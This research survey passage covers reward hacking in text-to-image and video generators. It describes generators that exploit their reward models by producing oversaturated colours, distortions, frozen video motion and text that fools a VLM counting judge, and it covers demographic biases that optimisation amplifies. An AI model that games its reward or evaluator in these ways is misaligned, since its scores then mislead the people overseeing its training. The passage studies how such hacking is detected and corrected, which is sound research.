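More comparisons don't reduce errors caused by information missing from the reward model's input. The clearest example is the LAION aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, so no number of ratings could train it to penalise an image that doesn't match. Similarly, a reward model that shrinks every image before scoring it can't be trained to assess details lost in the shrinking.

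Such a reward model may still be useful for sorting, because the average is right for images like those that people rated. But training a generator can change the mix of images behind that average. *PRDP* (2024) reports that when DDPO trained a generator on the aesthetic predictor without a KL penalty, the generator produced similar images for every prompt. A reward model that also took the prompt as input could have penalised images that didn't match it, but more ratings alone would not have solved the problem.

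## How reward hacking is detected and what it looks like

A generator's training score can rise even when it is reward hacking, as Ban and colleagues found with FLUX.2-dev. Developers therefore compare the score with something the generator was not trained on, such as another judge's scores, measurements of the pictures, or people's opinions. They have found garish colours, empty backgrounds, distorted bodies and videos that lose their motion this way, but each check misses some failures.

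Statistics from the training log are a poor way to detect reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* tested whether they could give a warning. It generated 50 images per prompt at training step 300, after hacking had begun, and found that the reward statistics differed drastically between prompts. Neither the mean nor the standard deviation of the rewards changed in a clearly unusual way when the generator collapsed. The KL divergence spiked, but the generator was training on several rewards that all changed suddenly at the same time, so the spike could not show which one was responsible.

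### A second judge

The easiest outside check is to score the generator's images with a held-out model, one that isn't used in training. If the held-out score falls while the training score rises, the generator may have started to exploit the reward model it is trained on. Black and colleagues used the LAION aesthetic predictor as the held-out model when they trained a generator on ImageReward.

To compare several methods fairly, *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trained each until its aesthetic score neared 6.0, then compared them on other measures. It also tracked results at higher scores. Its own method held up well until the aesthetic score reached about 7, then got slightly worse on the other measures.

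A fall in the held-out score does not prove reward hacking, since the two judges may score styles differently. A rise is even weaker evidence against it, because the judges may share the error that the generator is exploiting. HPSv2, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor all build on CLIP, so a picture that one of them overrates may also be overrated by the others. Judges trained on the same preference data can also learn the same annotators' habits. Even using a judge from a different model family offers limited protection, as Bhatnagar's experiment with two VLMs showed.

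The held-out judge also has to measure what might have gone wrong. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) trained a generator on GenEval and took a higher CLIP score as a sign that the improvement was not reward hacking. A higher CLIP score suggests that the pictures fit their prompts better, but it is little evidence of whether the objects are distorted or the background is missing. Liang and colleagues found that training on GenEval alone often produced the right objects in simplified scenes with missing backgrounds. In its other experiments, *Reward Score Matching* plotted reward against the diversity of the pictures as a second check.

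### Diversity and image statistics

A generator's variety only becomes visible when someone compares several images for the same prompt. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, measured it with DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgements of visual similarity. If $z(x)$ is the network's list of numbers for picture $x$, scaled to length 1, the diversity of a set of pictures is

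$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - z(x)^{\top} z(x')\,\big] = 1 - \big\|\mathbb{E}[z(x)]\big\|^2$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two pictures drawn independently. Identical pictures give 0. If half the pictures have one style and half another, and the two styles have perpendicular embeddings, the diversity is 0.5.

Passaro and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward for preserving the original generator's range of pictures. The resulting model matched the peak reward of generators trained with only a KL penalty, but its pictures were up to 29% more diverse. Comparing peak rewards alone would not have revealed this difference.

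A generator could score high on diversity by producing a wide variety of broken pictures. The measure also summarises each picture as a whole, so it may barely change when a generator depicts a narrower range of people.

Passaro and colleagues also used the Fréchet distance, the measure behind FID, to compare the trained generator's pictures with the original generator's. A large distance means that the pictures have changed, but it isn't enough to identify reward hacking, because useful training changes them too.

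Simpler statistics can track a suspected bias. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that standard reward models often overvalue bright light, high contrast, sharp detail and compositions centred on people. In one example, an image optimised for HPSv3 scored highly but broke specific requirements in the prompt. A developer could plot average brightness or contrast during training and investigate a sudden rise. This check works only for properties the developer has chosen to measure, and a higher value may be appropriate for the prompt.

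### Asking people

In a blind comparison, people see two generators' outputs for the same prompt, in random order, without being told which generator made which. This comes closest to measuring the true objective, but the result depends on what raters are asked. Mao and colleagues' raters, for example, judged one trained generator better than the original on aesthetics but worse on image quality. Asking only which picture was better would have combined the two judgements. Raters who see one pair at a time also can't tell that a generator draws the same face for every prompt.

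Annotators seem to agree more when asked narrower questions. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five annotators judge part of their video data in two ways. The annotators agreed 77% of the time when deciding whether a single video passed or failed a specific criterion, but 55% of the time when choosing between two videos. The gap remained after correcting for chance agreement, at 0.49 versus 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

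Developers can also inspect high-scoring outputs by hand, and they often discover new kinds of hack this way. Some hacks are obvious from a single picture, such as the garbled, unrequested text that Ban and colleagues saw in images from generators trained on certain reward models. They also saw generators drift towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. This drift was harder to judge from one image, so they compared the output with the original generator's image for the same prompt.

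Hand inspection covers few images and depends on what the inspector notices. It can also give a paper's readers a flattering impression. Black and colleagues inspected the saved versions of each generator and took their sample pictures from the last one before it began to deteriorate. This is a sensible way to choose a version, but the samples don't show how the generator deteriorated with further training.

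### One generator trained on four rewards

Hong and colleagues, in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, combined several of these checks. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds a picture from a sequence of tokens, much as a language model writes text, instead of removing noise. The main experiments used its one-billion-parameter version. Training lasted about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

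- HPS, the CLIP-based preference model
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the objects in the prompt
- a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and the object detector together

Hong and colleagues tracked eight scores during training, including the three rewards. Training on the detector or the fine-tuned VLM raised that reward but lowered HPS, the LAION aesthetic score and DeQA, a measure of image quality. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but made the images worse at showing the right objects and matching the prompt. They plotted only the first 1,200 steps of the HPS run because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains.

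PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently with any of the four rewards. PickScore and HPS are both CLIP models trained on human preferences, so sharing a backbone doesn't guarantee that two scores will rise together. The aesthetic predictor also uses CLIP, and its score did rise with HPS. A developer who used it as the only held-out judge would have seen both scores rise and no sign of reward hacking.

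The images fit these curves. HPS produced vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and adding the detector did not remove the oversaturation. The detector and the fine-tuned VLM produced simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Liang and colleagues describe a similar split in diffusion models, where preference rewards led to recurring styles, colours and templates. Rewards based on programmed checks typically caused more severe damage, such as missing backgrounds and repeated structures, sometimes very early in training.

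Hong and colleagues found another kind of fault in the pictures under all four rewards: bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines, and a human body merged with a bear's head. They call this a systematic blind spot, because none of the rewards reliably detects malformed objects.

### Clean and distorted pictures

Hong and colleagues measured the blind spot with 202 pairs of generated images. Each pair came from the same prompt, and people had labelled one image as clean and the other as containing artefacts. The researchers then checked which image each reward scored higher, counting a tie as half correct. The table includes ArtifactReward, a new reward they built to detect these artefacts.

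| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Fine-tuned VLM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
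| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The existing rewards ranged from 39% to 68%, but similar percentages can result from different problems. HPS never gave a tied score and did little better than chance. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs and was right in 46 of the other 59. It mostly failed to detect distortions, so training on it would do little to discourage them. MANIQA and the aesthetic predictor scored the distorted image higher at a rate unlikely by chance, so training on them could encourage distortions.

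For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPS scored a clean image 0.280 and a distorted one 0.299. The detector gave both 1.0, presumably because it found the bird and the scissors in the right places. ArtifactReward scored the clean image 0.84 and the distorted one 0.48.

These results show that the rewards often fail to penalise distortions, but not that training caused the distortions. In a later test, GPT-4o graded pictures from the original one-billion-parameter Janus-Pro as less realistic than those from any of the trained versions, so some of the distortions may have been present before training.

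### How ArtifactReward works

ArtifactReward asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM, whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. If the model gives the answers "yes" and "no" probabilities $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Hong and colleagues did not retrain the VLM. They improved the question, using about 200 labelled images and a loop of three steps:

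1. Ask the current question about the labelled images and collect the ones it gets wrong.
2. Have a language model explain samples of these mistakes and rewrite the question to avoid them.
3. Score each new question by the probability it leads the VLM to give to the correct labels, keep the best few, and repeat.

The first version of the question was whether anything in the image looked unrealistic. One of the improved versions lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the VLM to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. The 80% accuracy would be an optimistic estimate if any images used to tune the question were also among the 202 test pairs.

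The researchers added ArtifactReward to each of the four rewards and to T2I-R1, an existing mixture of HPS, the detector, the fine-tuned VLM and a question-answering model. They tested the results on WISE, whose prompts require world knowledge. One asks for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival and expects mooncakes. GPT-4o grades each picture, and the overall score is

$$0.7 \times \text{consistency} + 0.2 \times \text{realism} + 0.1 \times \text{aesthetics}$$

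where consistency means how well the picture matches what the prompt implies.

| Training reward | 1B alone | 1B with ArtifactReward | 7B alone | 7B with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.278 | | 0.469 | |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
| Object detector | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| Fine-tuned VLM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |
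| T2I-R1 | 0.392 | 0.404 | 0.516 | 0.535 |

ArtifactReward raised the overall score in all ten comparisons, mainly by improving realism. For the seven-billion-parameter generator trained on HPS, it raised realism from 0.475 to 0.661 and consistency from 0.416 to 0.426, but lowered the aesthetic grade from 0.653 to 0.582. Hong and colleagues accept the lower grade in exchange for less exaggerated colour.

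The table also shows that a held-out benchmark can miss reward hacking. Training the small generator on HPS alone raised its WISE score from 0.278 to 0.359, even though the other measures showed drops. The small generator was poor to begin with, so its gains may have outweighed the damage. Training the larger generator on HPS lowered its WISE score from 0.469 to 0.451, as realism fell and the aesthetic grade rose.

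On a second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned language models as judges, ArtifactReward again improved the combined score in all five comparisons for the small generator. People do not rate the images in either benchmark. ArtifactReward is itself a VLM, so a generator that learned to produce distortions VLMs overlook could score well on the reward and both benchmarks.

### Writing the number instead of drawing it

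Reward hacking can be easy to recognise by eye. In an early example, Black and colleagues used DDPO to train a generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, with LLaVA as the judge. The generator learned to write text that loosely resembled the number instead of learning to count, and LLaVA accepted it. One picture has "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

Researchers call this a typographic attack, in which text in a picture causes a model to misread what the picture shows. A second VLM might make the same mistake, especially if it also tends to follow text in images. A person would see the error at a glance. An object detector that counted turtles would also catch it, although Hong and colleagues' pairs show that a detector can overlook badly drawn objects.

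In another experiment, Black and colleagues rewarded an image generator for producing pictures with large JPEG files. The pictures eventually lost all recognisable content and became noise, which compresses badly and so makes large files. The reward measured file size correctly but did not depend on whether the picture showed anything, so a more accurate measurement would not have helped.

### Video edits that lose their motion

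A video model can hack its reward by removing motion, a failure that can't be seen in any single frame. Many measures of video quality reward consistency between neighbouring frames, and the easiest way to make frames consistent is to keep everything still. For example, an editing program told to change a walking person's coat might score higher if it stops the person walking.

In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models detect reduced motion. They took edited videos from VE-Bench, which covers 120 source videos and eight editing models, and made three versions of each edit with less motion. One keeps every second frame and shows it twice, one keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times, and one repeats the first frame throughout. All three are as long as the original edit. The last column of the table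 gives the share of cases in which any of the altered versions scored highest.

| Score | Original edit | Every 2nd frame | Every 4th frame | Frozen | Altered version scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward, motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98% |
| VideoReward, overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 | 76% |
| VideoReward, fit to the text | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22% |
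| VideoScore-v1.1 | 3.378 | 3.357 | 3.357 | 3.392 | 80% |

Three of the four candidates have reduced motion, so choosing at random would pick one of them 75% of the time. The 76% and 80% therefore look more like random choice than a preference for stillness. The 98% for VideoReward's motion-quality output is well above chance, and on average that output gave a completely frozen clip a better score than the original.

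Human raters preferred the original videos. Li and colleagues asked 25 people to compare pairs of videos made from 30 sources, shown side by side in random order, and choose the one that better carried out the editing instruction. Across 500 votes, raters chose the original 96% of the time against the version with every second frame and 98% against the version with every fourth. The motion-quality output agreed with the majority of raters on only 20% of the every-second-frame pairs and 10% of the every-fourth-frame pairs. Claude Opus 4.8, a general VLM, did somewhat better. Grading a separate set of edits from 1 to 7, it gave originals 5.29 and frozen clips 3.71, but it gave the version with every second frame 5.38, slightly more than the originals.

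This experiment only tests how the reward models rank clips that the researchers made, so the 98% does not predict how often a generator trained on VideoReward would stop moving. When Li and colleagues selected the best of several ordinary edits, they saw no comparable loss of motion, probably because none of the candidates was as still as the altered clips.

Fine-tuning video generators on other rewards, using a version of DRaFT, changed how much the videos moved. One reward combined fit to the instruction, preservation of the source video and consistency between frames. It reduced motion by 61% on one editing system, in videos that had started with real movement, but increased motion by 19% on a second system. Training the second system on a VideoScore reward cut motion by 42%, and a reward based on how smoothly pixels moved between frames cut it by 88%. These tests are small, with only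 eight source videos for the second system, and the results depend on both the reward and the generator.

The first system's score for fit to the text rose while its motion fell, so a held-out judge that scored only fit to the text would have shown an improvement. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues optimised the starting noise for individual videos. Motion fell by 55% while the text score rose from 0.61 to 0.72, and a VLM judge's scores did not reflect the lost motion. They detected the loss by measuring optical flow, the distance pixels appear to move between frames.

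Part of the problem is what information the reward model retains from the video. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal features of their base reward model. It distinguished originals from frozen clips 96% of the time, but from clips with every second frame only 53% of the time. Further training on altered clips did not solve this, so they added the differences between neighbouring frames as an extra input. They also trained the model to reject clips with random jitter, since a reward model that simply favoured movement would be easy to exploit. The resulting model scored the original highest in every VE-Bench case. Training with it changed motion by only 1% on the first system and 9% on the second.

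### Accuracy on other generators' videos

VideoReward's errors on altered clips raise the question of how well a reward model judges videos unlike its training data. Lian and colleagues trained video reward models on pass/fail labels for 250,000 videos from in-house generators, then tested the models on new videos of the same kind and on videos from other generators, including Wan2.2, Veo 3 and Seedance 1.0.

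The model's accuracy in judging physical plausibility and deformed bodies was 78.5% on the familiar kind of video and 80.1% on the unfamiliar kind, but its accuracy in judging fit to the prompt fell from 79.0% to 60.3%. With a different output design, accuracy on prompt fit fell from 72.4% to 31.9%, because the model gave many videos identical scores. Testing only on familiar videos would have made the two designs look fairly close.

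Lian and colleagues consider accuracy on unfamiliar generators the better guide to how useful a reward model will be. This test is harder, but it still uses ordinary videos rather than ones optimised to score high.

Two reward models had nearly the same accuracy but gave different results when used to train a generator. The first learned from pairs in which one video passed and the other failed. It could do well on these pairs by giving a few passing videos extremely high scores, and the generator might then learn to reproduce whatever those videos had in common. The second model also learned from pairs in which both videos passed. The loss for these pairs was lowest when the two scores were equal, which pulled the scores of passing videos closer together.

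| Reward model | Accuracy | Human fidelity after training | Motion quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail pairs only | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| With pass/pass pairs | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |

The motion-quality score comes from the same research project as the VideoReward output that favoured frozen clips in Li and colleagues' test. If the two share that flaw, some of the rise from 0.17 to 0.33 could reflect less movement rather than better movement. The human-fidelity score, an automatic measure of anatomy, clothing and identity, does not come from that project, but it does not measure how much people move. Measuring optical flow in both sets of videos would help show whether movement decreased.

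### A case where the judge held up

Some experiments find no reward hacking. In *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write Python programs that animate physical scenes, such as a ball rolling off a ramp. The computer runs each program, and VLMs answer 4 to 12 true-or-false questions about the resulting video. The program earns a reward of 1 if every answer is "true" and 0 otherwise.

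Wang and colleagues first trained a seven-billion-parameter model on correct examples, then used GRPO for 150 steps. People checked the videos at each stage, and the researchers compared these human judgements with those of a VLM that had not supplied the training reward.

| Stage | Passed by the test VLM | Passed by people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
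| After training on examples | 4.4% | 6.1% | 88.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.1% | 15.8% | 88.7% |

Agreement between people and the VLM was almost the same before and after reinforcement learning, and people passed more videos than the VLM did. If the model had learned mainly to fool VLMs, the VLM's pass rate should have risen above the human rate.

The reported 88.2% agreement must cover a different set of attempts from the pass rates, perhaps only those that produced a playable video. If people passed 6.1% of attempts and the VLM passed 4.4%, they could disagree on at most 10.5%, so agreement would be at least 89.5%. Overall agreement can also stay high because most attempts are clear failures. A more direct measure of hacking would be the share of VLM-approved videos that people reject, compared before and after reinforcement learning. In an earlier test on videos from DeepSeek-R1,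 a much larger model that had not been trained on this reward, people rejected 108 of the 721 videos that the VLM passed, or 15%.

Wang and colleagues point to three precautions that could explain why the judge held up. Each video had to pass several questions, so fooling the judge on only one earned no reward. Three VLMs voted on each video during training. A fourth did the testing, although it belongs to the same Qwen family as one of the three. A KL penalty can't be the reason, because the researchers didn't use one.

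Running the code probably helped as well, because a program that crashes gets no reward, however convincing its code looks. Wang and colleagues compared their reward, which came from a VLM given the videos, with one from a language model given only the code. The language model agreed with people 69.1% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the VLM. People rejected 162 of the 428 attempts that the language model approved. Training on the language model's reward also gave worse final results, even though that reward rose steadily.

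For the seven-billion-parameter model, this requirement may account for most of the gain. Reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that produced a playable video from 30.0% to 81.5%. The VLM passed about 15% of playable videos before training and 14% after. The model mostly learned to write working programs, which the computer could check without a learned judge. Training may therefore have done little to exploit the VLMs' blind spots.

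A 32-billion-parameter model gives a better test of the learned judge. Among attempts where the original model and both trained versions all produced a playable video, reinforcement learning raised the share the VLM passed from 24% to 44%. People agreed with the VLM on 86.9% of the trained model's results. That is evidence against severe hacking, but the stage-by-stage human comparison covered only the smaller model.

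The form of the output may also matter, because a program that draws balls and ramps can't easily produce the faint textures that an image generator can learn. But it could write a misleading caption on the screen, as DDPO's generator did with its turtles, so generating code doesn't rule out reward hacking. Training was also short, and most attempts still failed at the end, so the model still had many ways to improve without hacking the reward. Training for longer and removing the safeguards one at a time would show which ones the result depends on.

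## Biases about people that optimisation amplifies

People would immediately reject some of a reward model's errors, such as the picture of turtles with a misspelt number written above them. The model learns other errors from the raters themselves. If people choose portraits partly because the subject is good-looking, a reward model trained on their choices will overrate good-looking subjects, and a generator trained on its scores will produce more of them.

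Collecting more votes can correct a careless label, but it reproduces a bias that most raters share. Suppose two portraits are equally good and 60% of people choose the one with the more attractive face. A single vote favours that portrait 60% of the time, a majority of 9 votes 73%, and a majority of 99 votes 98%. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a judge trained on single votes would learn a score gap of about 0.4 between the portraits, and one trained on 99-vote majorities would learn a gap of almost 4. The judge would also do well on any accuracy test built from the same people's votes.

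### Sexualised pictures of women

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested how optimisation changes the people in pictures by using ReNO to optimise the starting noise of three one-step generators. Their prompts described full-body photos and combined two genders, six racial or ethnic groups and 35 everyday situations, such as eating a pizza or holding a book. An automatic classifier flagged sexual content before and after optimisation, and a second program measured what share of the visible person was exposed skin.

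PickScore had the largest effect. Averaged over the generators, it raised the share of flagged pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may flag women's bodies more readily, but the skin measurement doesn't depend on the classifier and shows a similar gap.

PickScore's training data may be part of the reason, since some Pick-a-Pic users typed sexual prompts and chose pictures to suit them. Those choices were right for their prompts but shouldn't carry over to a prompt such as "a woman eating a pizza". Most raters would probably reject the resulting images, so more votes on ordinary prompts could help.

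### Changes in perceived race and gender

In a second experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts that named an occupation but no race or gender. They searched for starting noise that made the generator draw, for example, an Asian woman from a prompt for just a doctor. They then ran ReNO from that noise and checked whether the person's appearance changed. They classified each picture by comparing its CLIP embedding with average embeddings of portraits of real people who had stated their own race and gender.

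Optimisation with HPS changed 89.2% of the pictures of non-White people into pictures of White people, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Pictures that initially showed White people nearly always still did after optimisation. Optimisation with ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the pictures of women into pictures of men.

A person who saw only the finished picture of a doctor would see no reason to reject it. They could notice the change only by comparing that picture with the starting one or by comparing many pictures, and raters for preference datasets are seldom asked to do either.

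Some of this drift may come from the generators. The researchers had to search for the starting noise because these generators rarely draw such people unprompted, so almost any disturbance might push a picture back towards the usual White doctor. Two results suggest that the reward models contribute too. The effect differed greatly between reward models, and when the researchers ran ReNO in reverse to lower the score, non-White people mostly stayed non-White. The labels are also uncertain, because the classifier and some of the reward models both use CLIP. Optimising a CLIP-based score might change a picture's embedding more than its visible appearance.

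### Scores for matched pictures

The researchers then scored existing sets of pictures that differ mainly in the subject's race or gender, so neither a generator nor an optimiser could affect the result. HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest on average and those of Asian people lowest, even for prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". VQAScore ranked pictures of White people highest for flattering descriptions and much lower for unflattering ones.

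Occupations produced the largest gender gaps. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that these gaps correlated with US employment statistics. Men's faces tended to score higher for occupations where most workers are men, and women's for occupations where most are women. However, men also scored higher in many mostly female occupations, while women did not score higher in mostly male ones. The gaps were smaller when the pictures included uniforms and workplaces, which give more evidence about the occupation than a face alone.

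CLIP shows the occupational pattern too, although it wasn't trained on preferences, so raters can't be the only source. The word "nurse" appears with women more often than with men in captioned web pictures, so a network trained on them may treat a female face as evidence that the picture fits the word.

Some of the matched pictures also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, so they aren't perfect counterfactuals. The optimisation results come from a single method applied to one-step generators, so they don't show what happens when developers train a generator on these scores.

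### From human votes to trained generators

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did train on them in *From Preferences to Prejudice*. They first examined preference pairs in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. In HPDv2, raters favoured the man for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they favoured the woman for 11 of 18, which is close to an even split.

The study then measured each judge's lean by having it score pictures of men and women against prompts that mentioned only a "person", and fine-tuned a video generator using each judge. It also included two deliberately biased judges, one trained on pairs in which the man was always labelled better and the other on pairs in which the woman was. The table gives each judge's lean in standard deviations, with positive values favouring men. The last column gives the approximate share of videos that showed a man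 when the prompt didn't specify gender, converted from the published bias score.

| Training reward | Judge's lean | Videos showing a man |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

The direction of a reward model's gender bias predicts which way the videos change, but the size of the bias doesn't predict how much they change. HPSv2.1 favours women only slightly, yet it changed the videos more than the reward model trained to favour women. Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward model because they expected it to reinforce the generator's existing imbalance. The result for HPSv2.1, which is nearly neutral by their measure, makes that doubtful.

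VLMs labelled the people in the videos, and their gender labels correlated at 0.89 with those of human annotators. The ethnicity results are harder to use because some published scores are below the measure's defined minimum.

### Attractive faces

The clearest evidence of a bias that raters share concerns attractiveness. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank sets of four faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. They were told to rank the faces either by image fidelity and quality or by aesthetic preference, and afterwards rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

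The main test compared only the two real photographs in each set, which removes most differences in image quality. Participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether the instruction asked for fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so ranking a face highly may have influenced some of the ratings.

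Mannering and colleagues tested whether judges had learned the same bias by using an editing model to change 40 facial attributes one at a time, producing 16,000 pictures. They correlated the strength of each edit with the score. For four of the five judges trained on preferences, "attractive" was the attribute that correlated most strongly with the score: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS, another preference model. For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30. It wasn't among the top five for CLIP, the starting point for several of these judges, so preference training probably introduced the bias.

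An edit meant to make a face more attractive may also change its age or the quality of the picture. On unedited photographs, attractiveness labels correlated moderately with HPSv3's scores, at 0.35 in both datasets tested, accounting for about 12% of the variation in scores.

Optimisation can make this bias override the prompt. When Mannering and colleagues prompted the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face", the images had an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of ReNO with HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. HPSv2.1's score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though its input included the prompt. The attractiveness figures come from a trained predictor that is right about 81% of the time on an attractive-or-not test, but a change this large is unlikely to be a measurement error.

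In a smaller run with 300 pictures, optimisation changed 61 faces from male to female and 3 from female to male, and nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. Fine-tuning a face generator on PickScore with DRaFT also made its faces younger and more feminine, and often turned non-White faces White.

Emotions requested in the prompt can also disappear. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, afraid or sad, then had models score both versions against a prompt describing the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the matching picture higher only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP, which has no preference training, did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time. Human raters asked which picture is better overall might well choose the smile, even though they would hardly make this mistake if asked which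 face looked angry.

### Leaderboards as skewed judges

Public leaderboards rank generators by votes. On LMArena, one of the best known, a visitor types a prompt, sees pictures from two generators and picks one. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, which rise with a win and fall with a loss, as in chess. If the voters share the raters' taste for attractive faces, a generator that has learned to produce such faces will rank higher on the leaderboard too, even though the voters seem to be an ideal held-out test.

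Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate such a contest between the less attractive real photograph from each set and the more attractive generated face. Over 10,000 runs, the generated faces led by an average of about 124 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real photographs were the more attractive side, they led by only about 12 points.

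The smaller lead in the second contest is unsurprising, because the average gap in attractiveness was only 10 points, compared with 34 in the first. The researchers also picked the faces to make the gap large, using ratings from the same people whose rankings decided the contest. The simulation shows that a leaderboard could go wrong in this way, but it doesn't measure how far any real one has. Real leaderboards also include many prompts without faces.

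The ranked models have often had preference training too. Mannering and colleagues found that 10 of the 18 generators on LMArena's open-weight leaderboard in August 2026 had been trained this way, 3 had not, and the other 5 were not documented either way.

### Removing attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues propose correcting a trained judge's scores. If $S$ is the judge's score and $A$ the predicted attractiveness of the face, the corrected score is

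$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

They choose the constants $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to minimise

$$\|S - \hat S\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat S)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, which is zero when knowing the attractiveness of a face reveals nothing about its score. The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims.

They fitted the correction on 1,000 pictures from each of five generators and tested it on 9,000 others from each. Across four judges, the correlation between score and attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it. For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

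The correction works for scoring pictures that already exist, but the researchers did not train a generator on it. Training would introduce a new weakness, because the attractiveness predictor is also a learned model. The correction subtracts points for attractiveness, so a generator could avoid the penalty by making faces that the predictor wrongly rates as plain. The method also covers only a bias that someone has already identified and can measure.

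Changing the instructions to raters can reduce bias before it enters the data. Asking raters about fidelity reduced the effect of attractiveness but did not eliminate it. ImageReward, whose annotators rated fidelity before ranking, was the least affected of the preference models, but it also differs from the others in its network and training images.

### Whether to take preferences as given

If people choose attractive faces, a reward model that predicts this is doing what its developers trained it to do. One can argue that these choices are the true objective, because a developer who corrects them replaces the raters' taste with their own, and no neutral authority can say which tastes are mistakes. Pleasing most people is also a practical default for a product. Guo and colleagues oppose a universal standard of beauty, but accept that a system may follow general preferences when the user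 hasn't asked for anything else.

This argument fails when the user has asked for something else, such as an unattractive or angry face. A judge that overrides this stated preference puts other people's average taste above the user's. There was also no single preference to take as given in the instruction experiment. People ranked the same kinds of faces differently when asked about fidelity than when asked about aesthetics, so whoever writes the question chooses part of the objective.

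Training a judge on a narrower question at least makes that choice explicit. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) describes a judge trained to assess only whether a picture suits the culture its prompt refers to, including details the prompt leaves out, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. It agreed with human judgements on 83.5% of pairs, against 76.8% for VQAScore and 68.0% for PickScore. The comparison favours the new judge, which was trained on pairs from the same benchmark. Chang and Chen had also removed the roughly 9% of pairs with the closest human scores. They did not test the judge as a training reward. A developer who combined several such judges would still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

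Another approach is to stop averaging different people's ratings. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated pictures, with around 15 people rating each one. Their reward model also takes information about the viewer as input. They used it to rewrite prompts for six people, who then compared the resulting pictures without knowing how each was made.

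| Pictures | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Optimised for the viewer's own taste | 1065 |
| Optimised for another participant's taste | 1038 |
| Not optimised | 1016 |
| Optimised on HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimised on Q-Align, a general quality judge | 922 |

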